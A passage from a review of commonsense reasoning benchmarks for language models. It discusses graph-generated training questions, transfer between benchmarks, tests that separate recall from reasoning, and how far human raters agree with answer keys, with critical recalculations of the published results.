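Later researchers kept the basic method but changed the questions. In *Multi-hop Commonsense Knowledge Injection Framework for Zero-Shot Commonsense Question Answering*, Guan, Cao and colleagues (2023) built questions from two linked ConceptNet triples. For example, a revolving door can be at a bank, and a bank is related to security. A question can mention the door and security and ask for the place that connects them. The wrong answers are other places with revolving doors that have no recorded link to security.

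RoBERTa trained on these questions together with the older ones scored 71.0% on CommonsenseQA, compared with 67.4% for the method of Ma and colleagues, a difference of 44 correct answers. The new questions closely resemble CommonsenseQA's, since in both, several options share a relation with the question concept, so the gain may partly come from a closer match in format. The improvement from 65.6% to 70.9% on MC-TACO, which tests how long events last and when they happen, is better evidence of transfer. The gains on PIQA and WinoGrande were under one point.

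Park, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Enhancing Zero-shot Commonsense Reasoning by Integrating Visual Knowledge via Machine Imagination*, added pictures because people seldom write down what everyone can see, such as that butter is usually too solid to dip toast in. Their system, IMAGINE, generates an image from each question and combines two probabilities for every option:

P(option) = (1 − λ) · P(from text) + λ · P(from image)

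The system trains on practice questions from ATOMIC and from collections of captioned images. With DeBERTa it averaged 77.9%, the highest score among these methods. Park and colleagues used the best value of λ for each benchmark. Finding that value seems to require answers from the benchmark, so the score may not be strictly zero-shot.

| DeBERTa-v3-large | Average over five benchmarks |
|---|---|
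| No training on questions | 45.6% |
| ATOMIC questions, original method | 71.8% |
| CAR | 73.9% |
| QADynamics | 76.0% |
| IMAGINE | 77.9% |
| Trained on each benchmark itself | 84.0% |
| People | 91.2% |

Park and colleagues also conclude that IMAGINE beats much larger models, including GPT-4. They list GPT-4's score on CommonsenseQA as 43.0%, but it scored 78.6% without a graph in the KnowGPT experiments. The low score probably reflects how the earlier researchers prompted GPT-4 or read its replies, so it's a poor basis for comparing GPT-4 with IMAGINE.

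### From one benchmark to another

Kejriwal and Shen (2020), in *Do Fine-tuned Commonsense Language Models Really Generalize?*, tested transfer between human-made benchmarks, without training questions from a graph. They trained a RoBERTa system on each of five benchmarks and tested it on all five. The fifth, CycIC, asks short questions about time, objects and events.

| Trained on | aNLI | HellaSwag | PIQA | SocialIQA | CycIC |
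|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aNLI | **81.9%** | 61.1% | 70.2% | 53.1% | 44.2% |
| HellaSwag | 68.1% | **83.5%** | 69.9% | 51.5% | 35.1% |
| PIQA | 68.0% | 56.4% | **75.6%** | 51.0% | 37.1% |
| SocialIQA | 68.8% | 60.4% | 68.7% | **76.9%** | 50.8% |
| CycIC | 62.8% | 49.0% | 62.8% | 49.3% | **81.1%** |
| Guessing | 50% | 25% | 50% | 33.3% | 20% |

Accuracy fell in all 20 cases where the training and test benchmarks differed. Kejriwal and Shen measure the fall as a share of the original score:

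performance loss = (accuracy when trained on the same benchmark − accuracy when trained on another) / accuracy when trained on the same benchmark

The loss in accuracy ranged from 7% (trained on aNLI, tested on PIQA) to 57% (trained on HellaSwag, tested on CycIC). This measure makes losses look smaller on two-option tests, because random guessing would lose only 34% on PIQA, compared with 75% on CycIC. Counting only accuracy above guessing raises the smallest loss from 7% to 21%.

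Some failures are on very easy questions. One CycIC question asks which is usually the biggest of an oven, a cargo aircraft, a bicycle, a desk and a bookcase. The system trained on CycIC got it right, while the other four gave the same wrong answer.

Kejriwal and Shen find that neither the difficulty of the benchmarks nor the number of answer options explains the pattern, and conclude that the models probably learned biases specific to each dataset. On the same development questions, Ma and colleagues report that untrained RoBERTa scored 65.5% on aNLI, 67.6% on PIQA and 47.3% on SocialIQA. Kejriwal and Shen's models, trained on a different benchmark from the one they were tested on, scored between five points lower and six points higher. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different systems, but it suggests that little of what a model learned from one benchmark carried over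 to the next.

RoBERTa trained on both of Ma and colleagues' sets of graph-generated questions scored higher on aNLI, PIQA and SocialIQA than any system that Kejriwal and Shen had trained on another benchmark. The number of training questions can't be the whole reason, since aNLI alone has about 170,000. Another reason may be that randomly drawn distractors contain fewer of the writing patterns that help a model on one benchmark but mislead it on the next.

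### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A model can answer a new test question correctly by matching familiar words. In *Exploring Strategies for Generalizable Commonsense Reasoning with Pre-trained Models*, Ma, Ilievski and colleagues (2021) trained language models on ProtoQA, a test where the model writes its own answers to questions about typical situations. One training question asked for a vegetable that people like to steam, and one answer was cauliflower. Cauliflower is also a correct answer to a test question asking for a vegetable as large as your head, so a model could answer it without considering size.

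The researchers changed 30 test questions slightly so that the right answers were different. A fine-tuned model's accuracy fell from 54.8% to 42.3%. The researchers acknowledge that the changed questions may be harder because people rarely write about such things. Even so, 44.7% of the model's answers were the same as before, which shows that its answers don't depend enough on the question.

Training on a narrow task can also damage a model's existing abilities. *Synthetic Data Generation for Training Diversified Commonsense Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, got worse at answering questions after training on CommonGen, where the task is to write a sentence that uses a few given words. Its average on three question-answering tests, including CommonsenseQA and PIQA, fell from 63.8% to 60.1%. On other writing tasks, a version trained on examples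 generated from the same words did better than both the original model and the one trained on CommonGen.

A model could transfer well between benchmarks and still do poorly on practical tasks. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) tested 23 models on four commonsense benchmarks, reworked versions of them, and eight practical tasks that depend on unstated social, physical or time-related knowledge. Benchmark scores consistently predicted performance on only a few of the practical tasks. The reworked versions ranked the models in much the same order and predicted no better. All five benchmarks that Ma and colleagues used have two to five options, one marked as right, so a model can improve on all of them by getting better at choosing between options, which most practical tasks do not provide.

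## Recent tests that separate recall from reasoning in large language models

By 2025, the best language models scored about as high as people on most of the older commonsense tests, but some test questions had appeared in their training text. A right answer could therefore come from remembering the question, knowing the fact behind it, or inferring the answer. Newer tests try to distinguish these possibilities. Most take their facts from a knowledge graph because it records which facts an answer depends on, so researchers can check whether a model knows those facts as well as whether it answers correctly. Models from 2024 to early 2026 were less accurate when they had to combine facts or reason about little-known people and places. They also gave many right answers without getting the underlying facts right.

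### Joining facts from ATOMIC

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Consistency of Commonsense in Large Language Models*, built a test called CoCo from ATOMIC, the graph of everyday events. It has about 39,000 sets of five-option questions at three levels.

| Level | Example (reworded) | Right answer | Sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation: one triple | What is the effect on someone of playing a football game? | feel tired | 18,000 |
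| Comprehension: the same triple with a broader event | What is the effect on someone of doing exercise? | feel tired | 13,060 |
| Application: two or three triples joined | What does someone want to do after feeling the effect of playing a football game? | take a rest | 7,942 |

Programs wrote all the questions. One language model proposed the broader events, such as "exercise" for a football game, and another removed implausible ones. Each application set also contains the single-fact questions that the joined question depends on, so Li and colleagues could check whether a model knew the facts behind its answer. They calculate two scores from this:

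application score = (joined question and all its facts right) / (all its facts right)

faithfulness score = (joined question and all its facts right) / (joined question right)

The table gives the scores of three of the seven models they tested, published in July 2025.

| Score | GPT-4o | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | Mistral, 7 billion | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single facts | 79.8% | 63.7% | 60.9% | 90.5% |
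| Broader versions of facts the model knew | 87.4% | 80.7% | 78.7% | 94.4% |
| Joined questions | 65.2% | 50.5% | 52.4% | 87.8% |
| Application | 75.1% | 61.2% | 68.2% | 93.5% |
| Faithfulness | 49.7% | 40.4% | 42.9% | 90.3% |

GPT-4o, the strongest of the seven models, missed a quarter of the joined questions even when it had every fact right. Models that knew more facts were not always better at using them. Llama 3 knew more single facts than Mistral but was seven points worse at applying the facts it knew. Each of those application scores covers about 2,700 questions, too many for chance to explain the gap, though the two models were scored on different sets of questions.

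The comprehension scores are weaker evidence of understanding, because the broader question has the same right answer and a model may have learned separately that football is tiring and that exercise is tiring. A high score shows that the model's knowledge is consistent across the two levels, but not that it derived one fact from the other.

### Right answers without the facts

GPT-4o's faithfulness score means that it had all the facts right for only half of the joined questions it answered correctly. Li and colleagues interpret the low scores as a sign that models answer from partial knowledge or invented facts. But part of the shortfall arises because each question requires several facts. A model that gets 80% of single facts right, with its errors spread at random, will have all three facts right on only about half of the three-fact questions, however well it reasons.

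The published scores also allow a calculation that Li and colleagues do not report, which is how often GPT-4o was right when it had missed at least one fact. The share of questions on which it knew all the facts is

k = (accuracy × faithfulness) / application

and its accuracy on the remaining questions is

accuracy × (1 − faithfulness) / (1 − k)

For chains of two facts, k is 0.455 × 0.633 / 0.539, or 53%, and accuracy on the other 47% is 36%. The last column of the table shows the result for each type of question.

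| Type of joined question | All questions | All facts right | At least one fact wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two facts that point to the same answer | 81.7% | 90.9% | 73% |
| A chain of two facts | 45.5% | 53.9% | 36% |
| Two facts that identify an event, then a step from it | 57.9% | 72.0% | 50% |
| A chain of two facts and a third that point to the same answer | 75.5% | 83.6% | 71% |

Models scored 12 to 22 points higher on questions where they knew all the facts, so recall does matter. Yet GPT-4o scored well above the 20% expected from guessing on questions where it had missed a fact. When two facts point to the same answer, one of them may be enough. Li and colleagues inspected samples of such cases and found that models usually knew some of the required facts and occasionally reached the answer through entirely different ones.

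Ambiguous options also make a model look less knowledgeable than it is. The wrong answers to the football question include "get hurt" and "feel happy", both of which often follow a football game. A model that chose "feel happy" would count as not knowing that football is tiring. The CAR paper found the same fault in practice questions made from ATOMIC. One of CoCo's designers tried 100 questions chosen at random and got 87 right, so ambiguity probably accounts for some of the models' errors but not most.

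The chains were the hardest type for every model, possibly because of their wording. A program generated them from templates, and the unedited football question asks what someone wants to do "after the effect on PersonX after playing a football game". An undergraduate judged 94 of 100 sampled questions understandable, but low scores on questions worded like this may reflect trouble reading them as well as trouble joining two facts.

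The prompt also changed the results. Li and colleagues told the models to identify the main event, recall the relevant knowledge, and then deduce the answer. GPT-4o's application score rose from 75.1% to 80.4%, compared with 76.2% when they asked it to reason step by step. On the chains, its score rose from 53.9% to 60.0%. Some of its errors therefore occurred because it had not recalled knowledge it already had. *SCoRE* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same difficulty with a benchmark for longer chains of reasoning in commonsense scenarios.

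### Counting the steps behind older questions

Some questions in the older tests also need more inference than others. *Beyond Surface Simplicity* (Lian, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives the CommonsenseQA question "Where do all animals live?", with the options "the moon", "fairgrounds", "surface of earth", "meadow" and "zoos". Many animals live in meadows and zoos, so a person has to notice the word "all" and reject every place that leaves some animals out.

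Their method, ReComSBench, adds no new questions and uses no stored graph. Instead it builds a small set of triples for each existing question. Meta's Llama 3.1, in the version with 8 billion parameters, wrote out its reasoning several times, and a program extracted triples from each attempt. Among the attempts that ended in the right answer, Lian and colleagues chose the one with the fewest triples and removed those already contained in the question. The number left is the question's difficulty:

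difficulty = number of new triples in the shortest correct attempt

They then sorted the questions in each of four tests by difficulty and compared the easiest third with the hardest. ARC consists of science exam questions, and QASC questions require combining several facts. The table shows the scores, published in July 2025, that Llama 3.1 got when it answered without writing out any reasoning.

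| Test | Easiest third | Hardest third | Gap | Gap with the triples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 84.1% | 59.3% | 24.8 points | 6.9 points |
| OpenBookQA | 88.6% | 67.5% | 21.1 points | 10.8 points |
| ARC | 88.9% | 74.7% | 14.2 points | 0.0 points |
| QASC | 83.4% | 68.8% | 14.6 points | 6.2 points |

The 24.8-point gap on CommonsenseQA is far too large to be due to chance, since each third of the development set has about 400 questions. A single average therefore hides a wide range of difficulty, even on a benchmark that researchers usually treat as a test of knowledge.

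It is less clear that the difficulty comes from reasoning, because the model that took the test also produced the difficulty labels. If Llama 3.1 answers a question correctly in every attempt, the method picks the shortest of many correct explanations. If only one attempt succeeds, the method uses that explanation, however long it is. Questions that the model often gets wrong will therefore tend to receive higher difficulty labels, even if they need no more inference. Questions with a doubtful answer key, such as the one that marks "iowa" as the place to buy pork chops, would look hard for the same reason.

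Google's Gemma 2 provides a partial check because it was not used to produce the labels, which came from Llama 3.1. Its gap on CommonsenseQA was 19.6 points, so the labels reflect more than Llama 3.1's own mistakes. They could still reflect rare knowledge or faulty questions, which would cause errors in both models.

Lian and colleagues also gave Llama 3.1 the extracted triples with each question, which raised its CommonsenseQA accuracy from 73.2% to 83.8% and nearly closed the gap between easy and hard questions. They present this as a way to measure knowledge with the reasoning removed. But the triples come from an explanation that reached the right answer, and some of them are conclusions. For the question about animals, one of the triples is that the surface of the Earth satisfies universal habitat conditions. This almost gives the model the answer, a weakness that Sun and colleagues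 found in many human explanations.

They tried to score the reasoning itself, with little success. They measured how many of the required triples appeared in a model's explanation, then used this score to pick the correct answer from pairs of similar explanations, one ending in the right answer and one in a wrong answer. This method was correct 54.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Everyday inference about obscure people and places

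A question about a little-known person is harder for a model to answer from memory. *CoLoTa* (Toroghi, Guo and Sanner, 2025) builds such questions using Wikidata, a graph of facts about named people, places and things. It has 3,300 items, half yes-or-no questions and half claims to judge true or false. The researchers took items from two older tests and replaced famous names with obscure ones. They kept only items whose necessary facts are in Wikidata, and recorded those facts with the everyday rule that connects them to the answer.

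One original question was whether someone in Tokyo could take a taxi to the Metropolitan Museum of Art. The new version replaces Tokyo with Victor Povzner's hometown and the museum with the Jamjuree Art Gallery. According to Wikidata, Povzner was born in Vaughan, Canada, and the gallery is in Thailand. Both questions rely on the everyday rule that a taxi ride needs a reasonable distance and a road. A model that has learned this rule can still fail the new question because its training data contained nothing about Povzner.

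The accuracies in the next table date from April 2025. The researchers asked each model to reason step by step. Random guessing would be right about half the time.

| Model | Questions, original | Questions, obscure names | Claims, original | Claims, obscure names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 76% | 52% | 93% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 64% | 92% | 72% |
| OpenAI o1 | 88% | 67% | 93% | 71% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 73% | 52% | 92% | 66% |
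| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 65% | 50% | 84% | 42% |

Every model lost at least 15 points. The share of questions they answered varied much more. OpenAI o1 answered 97% of the questions about obscure names, while Llama 3.3 answered only 70%. If refusals count as errors, as the scores suggest, Llama 3.3 was right on about 71% of the questions it answered and o1 on about 69%. So Llama's lower accuracy on these questions came from declining to answer, which is reasonable for a question about an unfamiliar person. It did worse on the claims, where about 59% of its answers were correct.

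Toroghi and colleagues also scored responses from o1 and GPT-3.5 by hand, rating recall and reasoning separately. The factual score is the share of statements in a response that Wikidata supports. The reasoning score is the share of responses in which every step follows from the steps before it, so a response that starts from a false fact can still count as well reasoned.

| Model and task | Facts, original | Facts, obscure names | Reasoning, original | Reasoning, obscure names |
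|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, questions | 95% | 69% | 100% | 83% |
| o1, claims | 99% | 63% | 100% | 88% |
| GPT-3.5, questions | 63% | 54% | 90% | 89% |
| GPT-3.5, claims | 76% | 59% | 93% | 91% |

Obscure names harmed recall more than inference in all four cases. GPT-3.5 reasoned almost as well as before, while o1 also made more inference errors. GPT-3.5 made one such error when it noted that Dimitrie Cantemir was an Orthodox Christian and concluded that the director of a film about him would be unlikely to fast during Ramadan.

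The factual scores probably overstate the decline, because the researchers chose their obscure names from entities with few Wikidata triples. True statements about these people are more likely to be missing from the graph and so be scored as unsupported. The fall in accuracy also has more than one cause, since some new items include an extra step. The original taxi question names a city, but in the new version the model must first work out a hometown. The researchers also reworded unclear items, which should have made those easier.

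None of the published experiments placed the recorded Wikidata facts in the prompt to show how much of the loss comes from missing facts. They instead tested two systems that search the graph themselves. KB-Binder uses a language model to translate the question into a database query, and KGR checks a language model's draft statements against the graph. On the questions with obscure names, KB-Binder scored 8% and KGR scored 13%, far below any model without a graph, mainly because they seldom gave an answer. So even a graph that contains every necessary fact helps little if the system cannot work out which facts to look up.

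### Explaining why

A yes-or-no answer can be right by luck, so it is poor evidence of a model's reasoning. Toroghi, Moradi Kalarde and Sanner (2026), in *CommonWhy*, therefore wrote 15,000 questions that ask for an explanation. They began with everyday rules from CoLoTa and its two source tests, and had GPT-5.1 write more in the same style. One rule is that people do not need a visa to attend an event in a country that allows their fellow citizens to make short visits without one. Two people checked every rule, and a program found Wikidata entities that fit it.

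One resulting question is why the German politician Katarina Barley would not need a visa to travel to the UK. The accepted answers are that she is a German citizen, that she has diplomatic status, and that she is also a British citizen. Two people searched the graph for other valid causes, and the test includes those that both found. GPT-4o then judged whether a model's explanation was logically equivalent to any accepted answer.

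The researchers split the questions into two halves by how many Wikidata triples the entities have. Both halves use the same everyday rules, so the type of inference stays constant, which makes the comparison cleaner than CoLoTa's.

| System (2026 scores) | Less-known entities | Better-known entities |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 67.9% | 68.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 57.1% | 60.5% |
| GPT-5.1 with KGR and Wikidata | 56.2% | 62.3% |
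| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.8% | 46.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 40.9% | 41.6% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 39.2% | 43.4% |

Toroghi and colleagues conclude that every system does worse on less-known entities. For o3 and DeepSeek-V3.2, the two models designed for extended reasoning, the difference is under one point and could be chance, since the margin of error is about 1.5 points with 7,500 questions in each half. The largest loss was 6.1 points, for GPT-5.1 with KGR, whereas every language model lost at least 15 points on CoLoTa. The better-known half may contain few famous names, which would shrink the difference.

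The form of the question may also reduce the need for recall. "Why wouldn't she need a visa?" implies that she does not need one. A model that has never read about the person can suggest that her nationality exempts her, and it will often be right. The factual check is consistent with this and showed, as in CoCo, that a correct answer did not guarantee correct facts. Even in answers judged correct, all the models included statements that neither Wikidata nor Wikipedia supported, and they did so more often for less-known entities.

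The scoring could skew the results in either direction. A valid cause that the two annotators missed counts as wrong, and the researchers do not report how often GPT-4o's verdicts agreed with people's. GPT-5.1 also wrote many of the underlying rules, which might have helped it, though o3 scored eight to eleven points higher.

Adding the graph made little difference here. KGR, which used GPT-5.1 as its language model, scored about half a point higher than GPT-5.1 alone over the two halves. Wikidata contains the facts for every question, so the result again suggests that finding and using them is difficult. It also shows that answering requires an everyday rule, which Wikidata does not store, as well as the facts.

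### Naming ConceptNet's relations

In *Navigating Semantic Relations*, Gawin, Sun and Kejriwal (2025) took 100 English triples for each ConceptNet relation, hid the relation, and asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to supply it. They scored its answers against ConceptNet. For "car" and "vehicle", the right answer is IsA.

In one version, the prompt defined each relation and the model ranked the most likely ones. If the right relation is in position r, the score for that pair is

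1 / log₂(r + 1)

so first place earns 1, second place 0.63 and third place 0.5. Average scores were about the same whether the model listed its top three, five or ten relations, but dropped when it could name only one. For most pairs, its first choice was wrong.

In the other version, the prompt called the relations "Relation 1", "Relation 2" and so on, and gave three examples of each, so a model that had memorised ConceptNet's triples could not simply repeat the label. The model's agreement with the graph, measured by kappa, was 0.385 when it chose among five relations and 0.094 when it chose among all of them. If the full list had about 36 equally represented relations, these figures correspond to roughly 40% and 12% correct, compared with 20% and 3% for guessing. For 13 relations, the model chose IsA more often than the right answer.

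Gawin and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o mini falls well short of human common sense, but they did not test any people. ConceptNet's labels overlap, and many come from volunteers or dictionaries, so two sensible people might label the same pair differently. A person can also know that nets catch fish without being able to match that fact to one of three dozen relations. The result is stronger evidence that the model does this classification poorly than that it lacks the facts. The study dates from April 2025 and covers only one small model.

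### Consistency over repeated attempts

A model that knows an answer should give it every time. Lian and colleagues let models try each CommonsenseQA question up to five times and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. Retries solved another 17.7% of the questions for Llama 3.1 and 27.6% for the older Llama 2, so the models changed their answers on at least those shares of the questions. Some of these gains must be luck, because random guessing among five options would raise the score by 47 percentage points between the first attempt and the fifth.

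*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested consistency without a knowledge graph, using 100 short questions that invite an obvious wrong answer. One asks whether to walk or drive to return a rental car to an agency across the street. In March 2026, the best of eight models, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, gave the right answer in 80.3% of attempts, but was right in every attempt on only 74.0% of questions. The gap between these two measures averaged 10.3 points and was 16.3 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Tang describes ten attempts per question but also reports 300 responses per model, which would mean three attempts per question, and the published scores fit three. Ten attempts would give a model more chances to make a mistake, so the gap would probably be wider. There is no human baseline, and models released since March 2026 may do better.

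## Human agreement on what counts as common sense

A high accuracy score is weak evidence of common sense if most people would choose differently from the answer key, or if the questions test things people learn from books. When researchers gave CommonsenseQA and SocialIQA questions to new people, the majority choice matched the key on roughly seven questions in eight. People agree less when they judge answers or statements one at a time, and some CommonsenseQA questions do not test common sense.

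### Checking the answer keys with new people

In *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2024) checked 125 questions from CommonsenseQA, which is based on ConceptNet, and 125 from SocialIQA, which is based on ATOMIC. In one task, people saw a question with one option and rated that option from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). Each option received five ratings, and nobody rated two options for the same question. In the other task, five to ten people saw all the options and picked the best.

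On each benchmark, the option with the highest average rating differed from the answer key on 28 of the 125 questions, or 22.4%. The majority pick matched the key on over 87% of the questions. The 22.4% probably overstates the number of wrong keys, because averages of only five ratings are noisy. In one SocialIQA question, Ash retakes a failed test and redeems themselves, and people judge how Ash will feel. "Proud" averaged 4.8 and "relieved" 4.2, but nearly all of that gap comes from one person's rating of 2 for "relieved".

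The ratings also show that a second answer is often reasonable. On CommonsenseQA, the runner-up answer averaged 3.2, where 3 means plausible. Palta and colleagues read all 56 doubtful questions and mostly found ambiguity or a mismatch in meaning between the question and an option. They found no prominent issue in the vast majority of 56 other questions.

Doubtful questions lowered everyone's scores. The CommonsenseQA results below are consistent with 27 doubtful questions and 88 others, the number left after ten questions served as examples in the prompts.

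| Who answered | Doubtful questions | Other questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70.4% | 92.6% | 87.4% |
| Yi, 34 billion parameters | 70.4% | 90.9% | 86.1% |
| GPT-4 | 59.3% | 92.0% | 84.3% |
| LLaMA 2, 7 billion parameters | 55.6% | 67.0% | 64.3% |

Yi, a model from the Chinese company 01.AI, beat GPT-4 by two questions overall, but GPT-4 led by one on the questions whose answer keys were not in doubt. Flaws in the answer key could therefore change the order of two strong models, but the 20-point gap between GPT-4 and the small LLaMA 2 was clear despite them.

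A broader audit, *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025), found more disagreement. In it, 240 people used sliders to rate how far they agreed with the answers to 300 questions, 30 from each of ten tests. On average, 63.5% of people agreed with the answer key, and on 80 of the questions fewer than half did.

Eight of the ten tests came from the commonsense section of BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models. They cover SocialIQA, fantasy reasoning, moral permissibility, simple ethical questions, social support, irony, dark humour, and whether two lines of film dialogue have the same speaker. The other two, BigToM and ToMBench, test reasoning about what other people think. SocialIQA is the only test built from ConceptNet or ATOMIC, and CommonsenseQA is not included.

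The overall figure is therefore weak evidence about tests built from graphs. People can judge a dark joke differently even if they share the same everyday knowledge. In a later version of the audit, SocialIQA had 68% agreement, but this was based on only 180 answers, so the margin of error is at least seven points. One SocialIQA question asks why Jan, scared that a robber might be there, searched the house. The answer marked correct is "was afraid of criminals", but most people also found "be safe" and "secure" highly likely.

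### Measuring agreement with a group

Nguyen, Watts and Whiting cite this audit in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025, revised January 2026) as evidence that relabelling contradicts up to a quarter of benchmark labels. "Contradicts" is a little strong, because on a question with three or four options, the benchmark's answer can get less than half the votes and still be the most popular. The three researchers mainly argue that people hold different beliefs about what is obvious, so common sense has no single answer key. They propose measuring how well a person or a model agrees with a group.

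They used ratings of 4,407 short statements that Whiting and Watts had collected in September 2022 from 2,046 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person rated 50 random statements, and each statement received about 23 ratings. For each statement, people said whether they agreed with it and whether they thought most other people would.

The majority's answer to the first question becomes the reference. A person's consensus is the share of statements on which their own answer matches the majority. Their awareness is the share on which they correctly predict the majority, whatever they believe themselves. The score combines the two:

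commonsense score = √(consensus × awareness)

Someone who agrees with the majority on 40 of 50 statements and correctly predicts the majority's view on 45 has a consensus of 0.8 and an awareness of 0.9, so their score is √(0.8 × 0.9), or about 85%. Because the two values are multiplied, a person needs both to be high to score well.

Statements receive a score too, with consensus defined as the distance from an even split:

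statement consensus = 2 × |share who agree − 0.5|

Nineteen of 22 people agreed with the statement "Experience is imperative to run a country", which gives it a consensus of 0.73. Twenty-one of the 22 expected most others to agree, so its awareness is 0.95 and its score is √(0.73 × 0.95), or 83%. The median statement scored 70%, about what a statement gets if 80% of people agree with it and 82% expect most others to.

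Nguyen and colleagues asked 35 language models the same two questions and scored each model as if it were a person. They compared a model with each person using only the 50 statements that person had rated.

### Where the models fall among people

The typical person scored 79.4%. The models averaged 71.9%, and 25 of the 35 ranked below the human median. The best model, Mistral's Mixtral-8x22B, outscored 64.5% of the people. The table compares some of the models' scores with their accuracy on OpenBookQA, where people score 91.7%.

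| Model | Consensus | Awareness | Commonsense score | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x22B | 80.7% | 84.0% | 82.3% | 88.2% |
| GPT-4 (April 2024) | 78.0% | 83.3% | 80.6% | 97.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 80.2% | 80.7% | 80.4% | 77.6% |
| GPT-5 | 71.9% | 79.6% | 75.7% | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | 73.4% | 77.4% | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| GPT-4o | 72.5% | 77.9% | 75.2% | 96.6% |
| LLaMA 2, 13 billion parameters | 48.5% | 44.5% | 46.5% | 63.4% |

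GPT-4o scored 19 points higher than Mistral-7B on OpenBookQA but five points lower on agreement with people. Nguyen and colleagues found no significant correlation between the two scores across the 22 models that had both. Answering questions with a fixed answer key and agreeing with the public are thus partly separate abilities. The newest model in the study is GPT-5, released in August 2025, so the rankings do not cover current models.

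A low score on this measure does not always mean missing knowledge. GPT-5 correctly predicted the majority view about eight points more often than it shared that view, so part of its shortfall is a difference of opinion. Models can also score low because they treat a statement about what people typically do as a claim about everyone. GPT-4o knew why people open windows, but it sometimes rejected the statement "People open a window when they feel hot" because some people use a fan.

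The choice of statements also matters. About 38% came from aphorisms, news stories and political campaign emails. One of these statements is "We should support abortion and woman's right to choose", and 14 of the 35 models gave one answer for their own view and another for most people's. On that statement, agreement with the majority measures political opinion. ConceptNet and ATOMIC supplied 1,278 statements, or 29%, so the pooled scores mostly reflect other material.

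The majority answer is uncertain when people are divided. For the aphorism "Eighty percent of success is showing up", 12 of 21 people agreed. If two of them had disagreed, the reference answer would have reversed, yet a model that disagrees with the aphorism is penalized as much as one that denies a ball is round. Each person's score also has a margin of error of roughly 11 points over 50 statements, so some of the difference between people's scores is due to chance.

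People also have a small advantage because their own votes help decide the majority. When Nguyen and colleagues let each model vote too, its score rose by one to two points. Only one more model, an earlier version of GPT-4, then passed the human median, and the ranking of the models hardly changed.

The researchers also tested whether a model could stand in for a whole population. For example, they treated a model's 90% probability of answering "yes" as if 90% of a group had agreed. They then compared each statement's score in this simulated group with its score among real people. The best correlation was 0.43, for the open model Falcon-180B, and GPT-4o reached only 0.13. Scores from two random halves of the human sample correlated at 0.60. Each half had only about 11 ratings per statement, so some of the difference between the halves is sampling noise rather than real disagreement.

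Nguyen and colleagues conclude that benchmarks should report where a model falls among the people of a stated group, rather than treating human performance as one number. This recommendation applies more strongly to ATOMIC than to ConceptNet. People's scores were 9.4 points higher for facts than for opinions, and higher for statements about the physical world than for statements about social life. ConceptNet statements such as "A ball is round" are the kind people agree on, while ATOMIC mostly concerns motives and feelings. Palta and colleagues found the same contrast when people rated single answer options, with agreement of 0.64 on CommonsenseQA and 0.46 on SocialIQA, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Some ATOMIC statements were also badly worded, such as "If max accepts the job then max intends to to be employed", which may have lowered agreement about them.

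### Questions that test other kinds of knowledge

People can agree on an answer that isn't common sense, such as the capital of their country. According to Do and colleagues, Ernest Davis argues in his 2024 survey that many commonsense benchmarks contain a large share of questions about common facts, encyclopedic facts or expert knowledge. Do and colleagues give two examples from CommonsenseQA 2.0, a later set of yes-or-no questions: whether a male seahorse can give birth, and whether electrons are smaller than mesons, short-lived particles that an adult with excellent common sense may know nothing about.

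Davis considers the boundary between common sense and other knowledge too vague to be worth defining precisely. Do and colleagues tried to define it with eight criteria, each of which counts towards either common sense or "referenced" knowledge.

| Points to common sense | Points to referenced knowledge |
|---|---|
| People often learn it from their own experience | People can learn it from school, research or official media |
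| It concerns daily life or the use of everyday objects | It concerns science, nature or history |
| It rests on shared belief and observation | Someone has proved it or tested it |
| | It comes from a law, a convention or a definition |
| | It concerns a specific, named thing |

The same three researchers first labelled each question as commonsense or referenced, then judged it against the criteria a week later. A simple decision rule based on the criteria predicted their labels with 95% accuracy on CommonsenseQA and 85% on CommonsenseQA 2.0. With 100 questions per benchmark and a fifth held out for testing, that would be 19 and 17 correct predictions out of 20. The result shows that the researchers applied their idea of common sense consistently, but it doesn't show that other people share it.

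Some cases remain hard to classify. One of Davis's own examples of common sense is that nobody can walk from Central Park to the Golden Gate Bridge in fifteen minutes. It names two places, which is a reason to class it as referenced knowledge, but anyone who knows that they are in cities far apart can work it out from everyday experience of walking.

By these criteria, 56% of the CommonsenseQA 2.0 sample needed referenced knowledge (plus or minus ten points), about twice the 27% in the original CommonsenseQA. On a larger sample of 300 CommonsenseQA 2.0 questions, three of four models scored four to seven points lower on the commonsense questions than on the others, and ChatGPT scored two points higher. Each gap has a margin of error of about ten points, so all of them could be due to chance.

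Davis's criticism therefore applies to CommonsenseQA, but it has little effect on the scores. If 27% of the questions need referenced knowledge and models do up to seven points better on them, removing those questions would lower a model's accuracy by two points at most. The criticism matters more for what the test can be said to measure.

Do and colleagues did not label SocialIQA, but they found mostly commonsense knowledge in 50 questions from aNLI, which also describes everyday situations. SocialIQA would therefore probably fare better than CommonsenseQA on this point. The ATOMIC facts behind SocialIQA are closer to daily life than the ConceptNet facts behind CommonsenseQA, which include more book knowledge, but they are also more open to dispute.

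### The case for fixed answer keys

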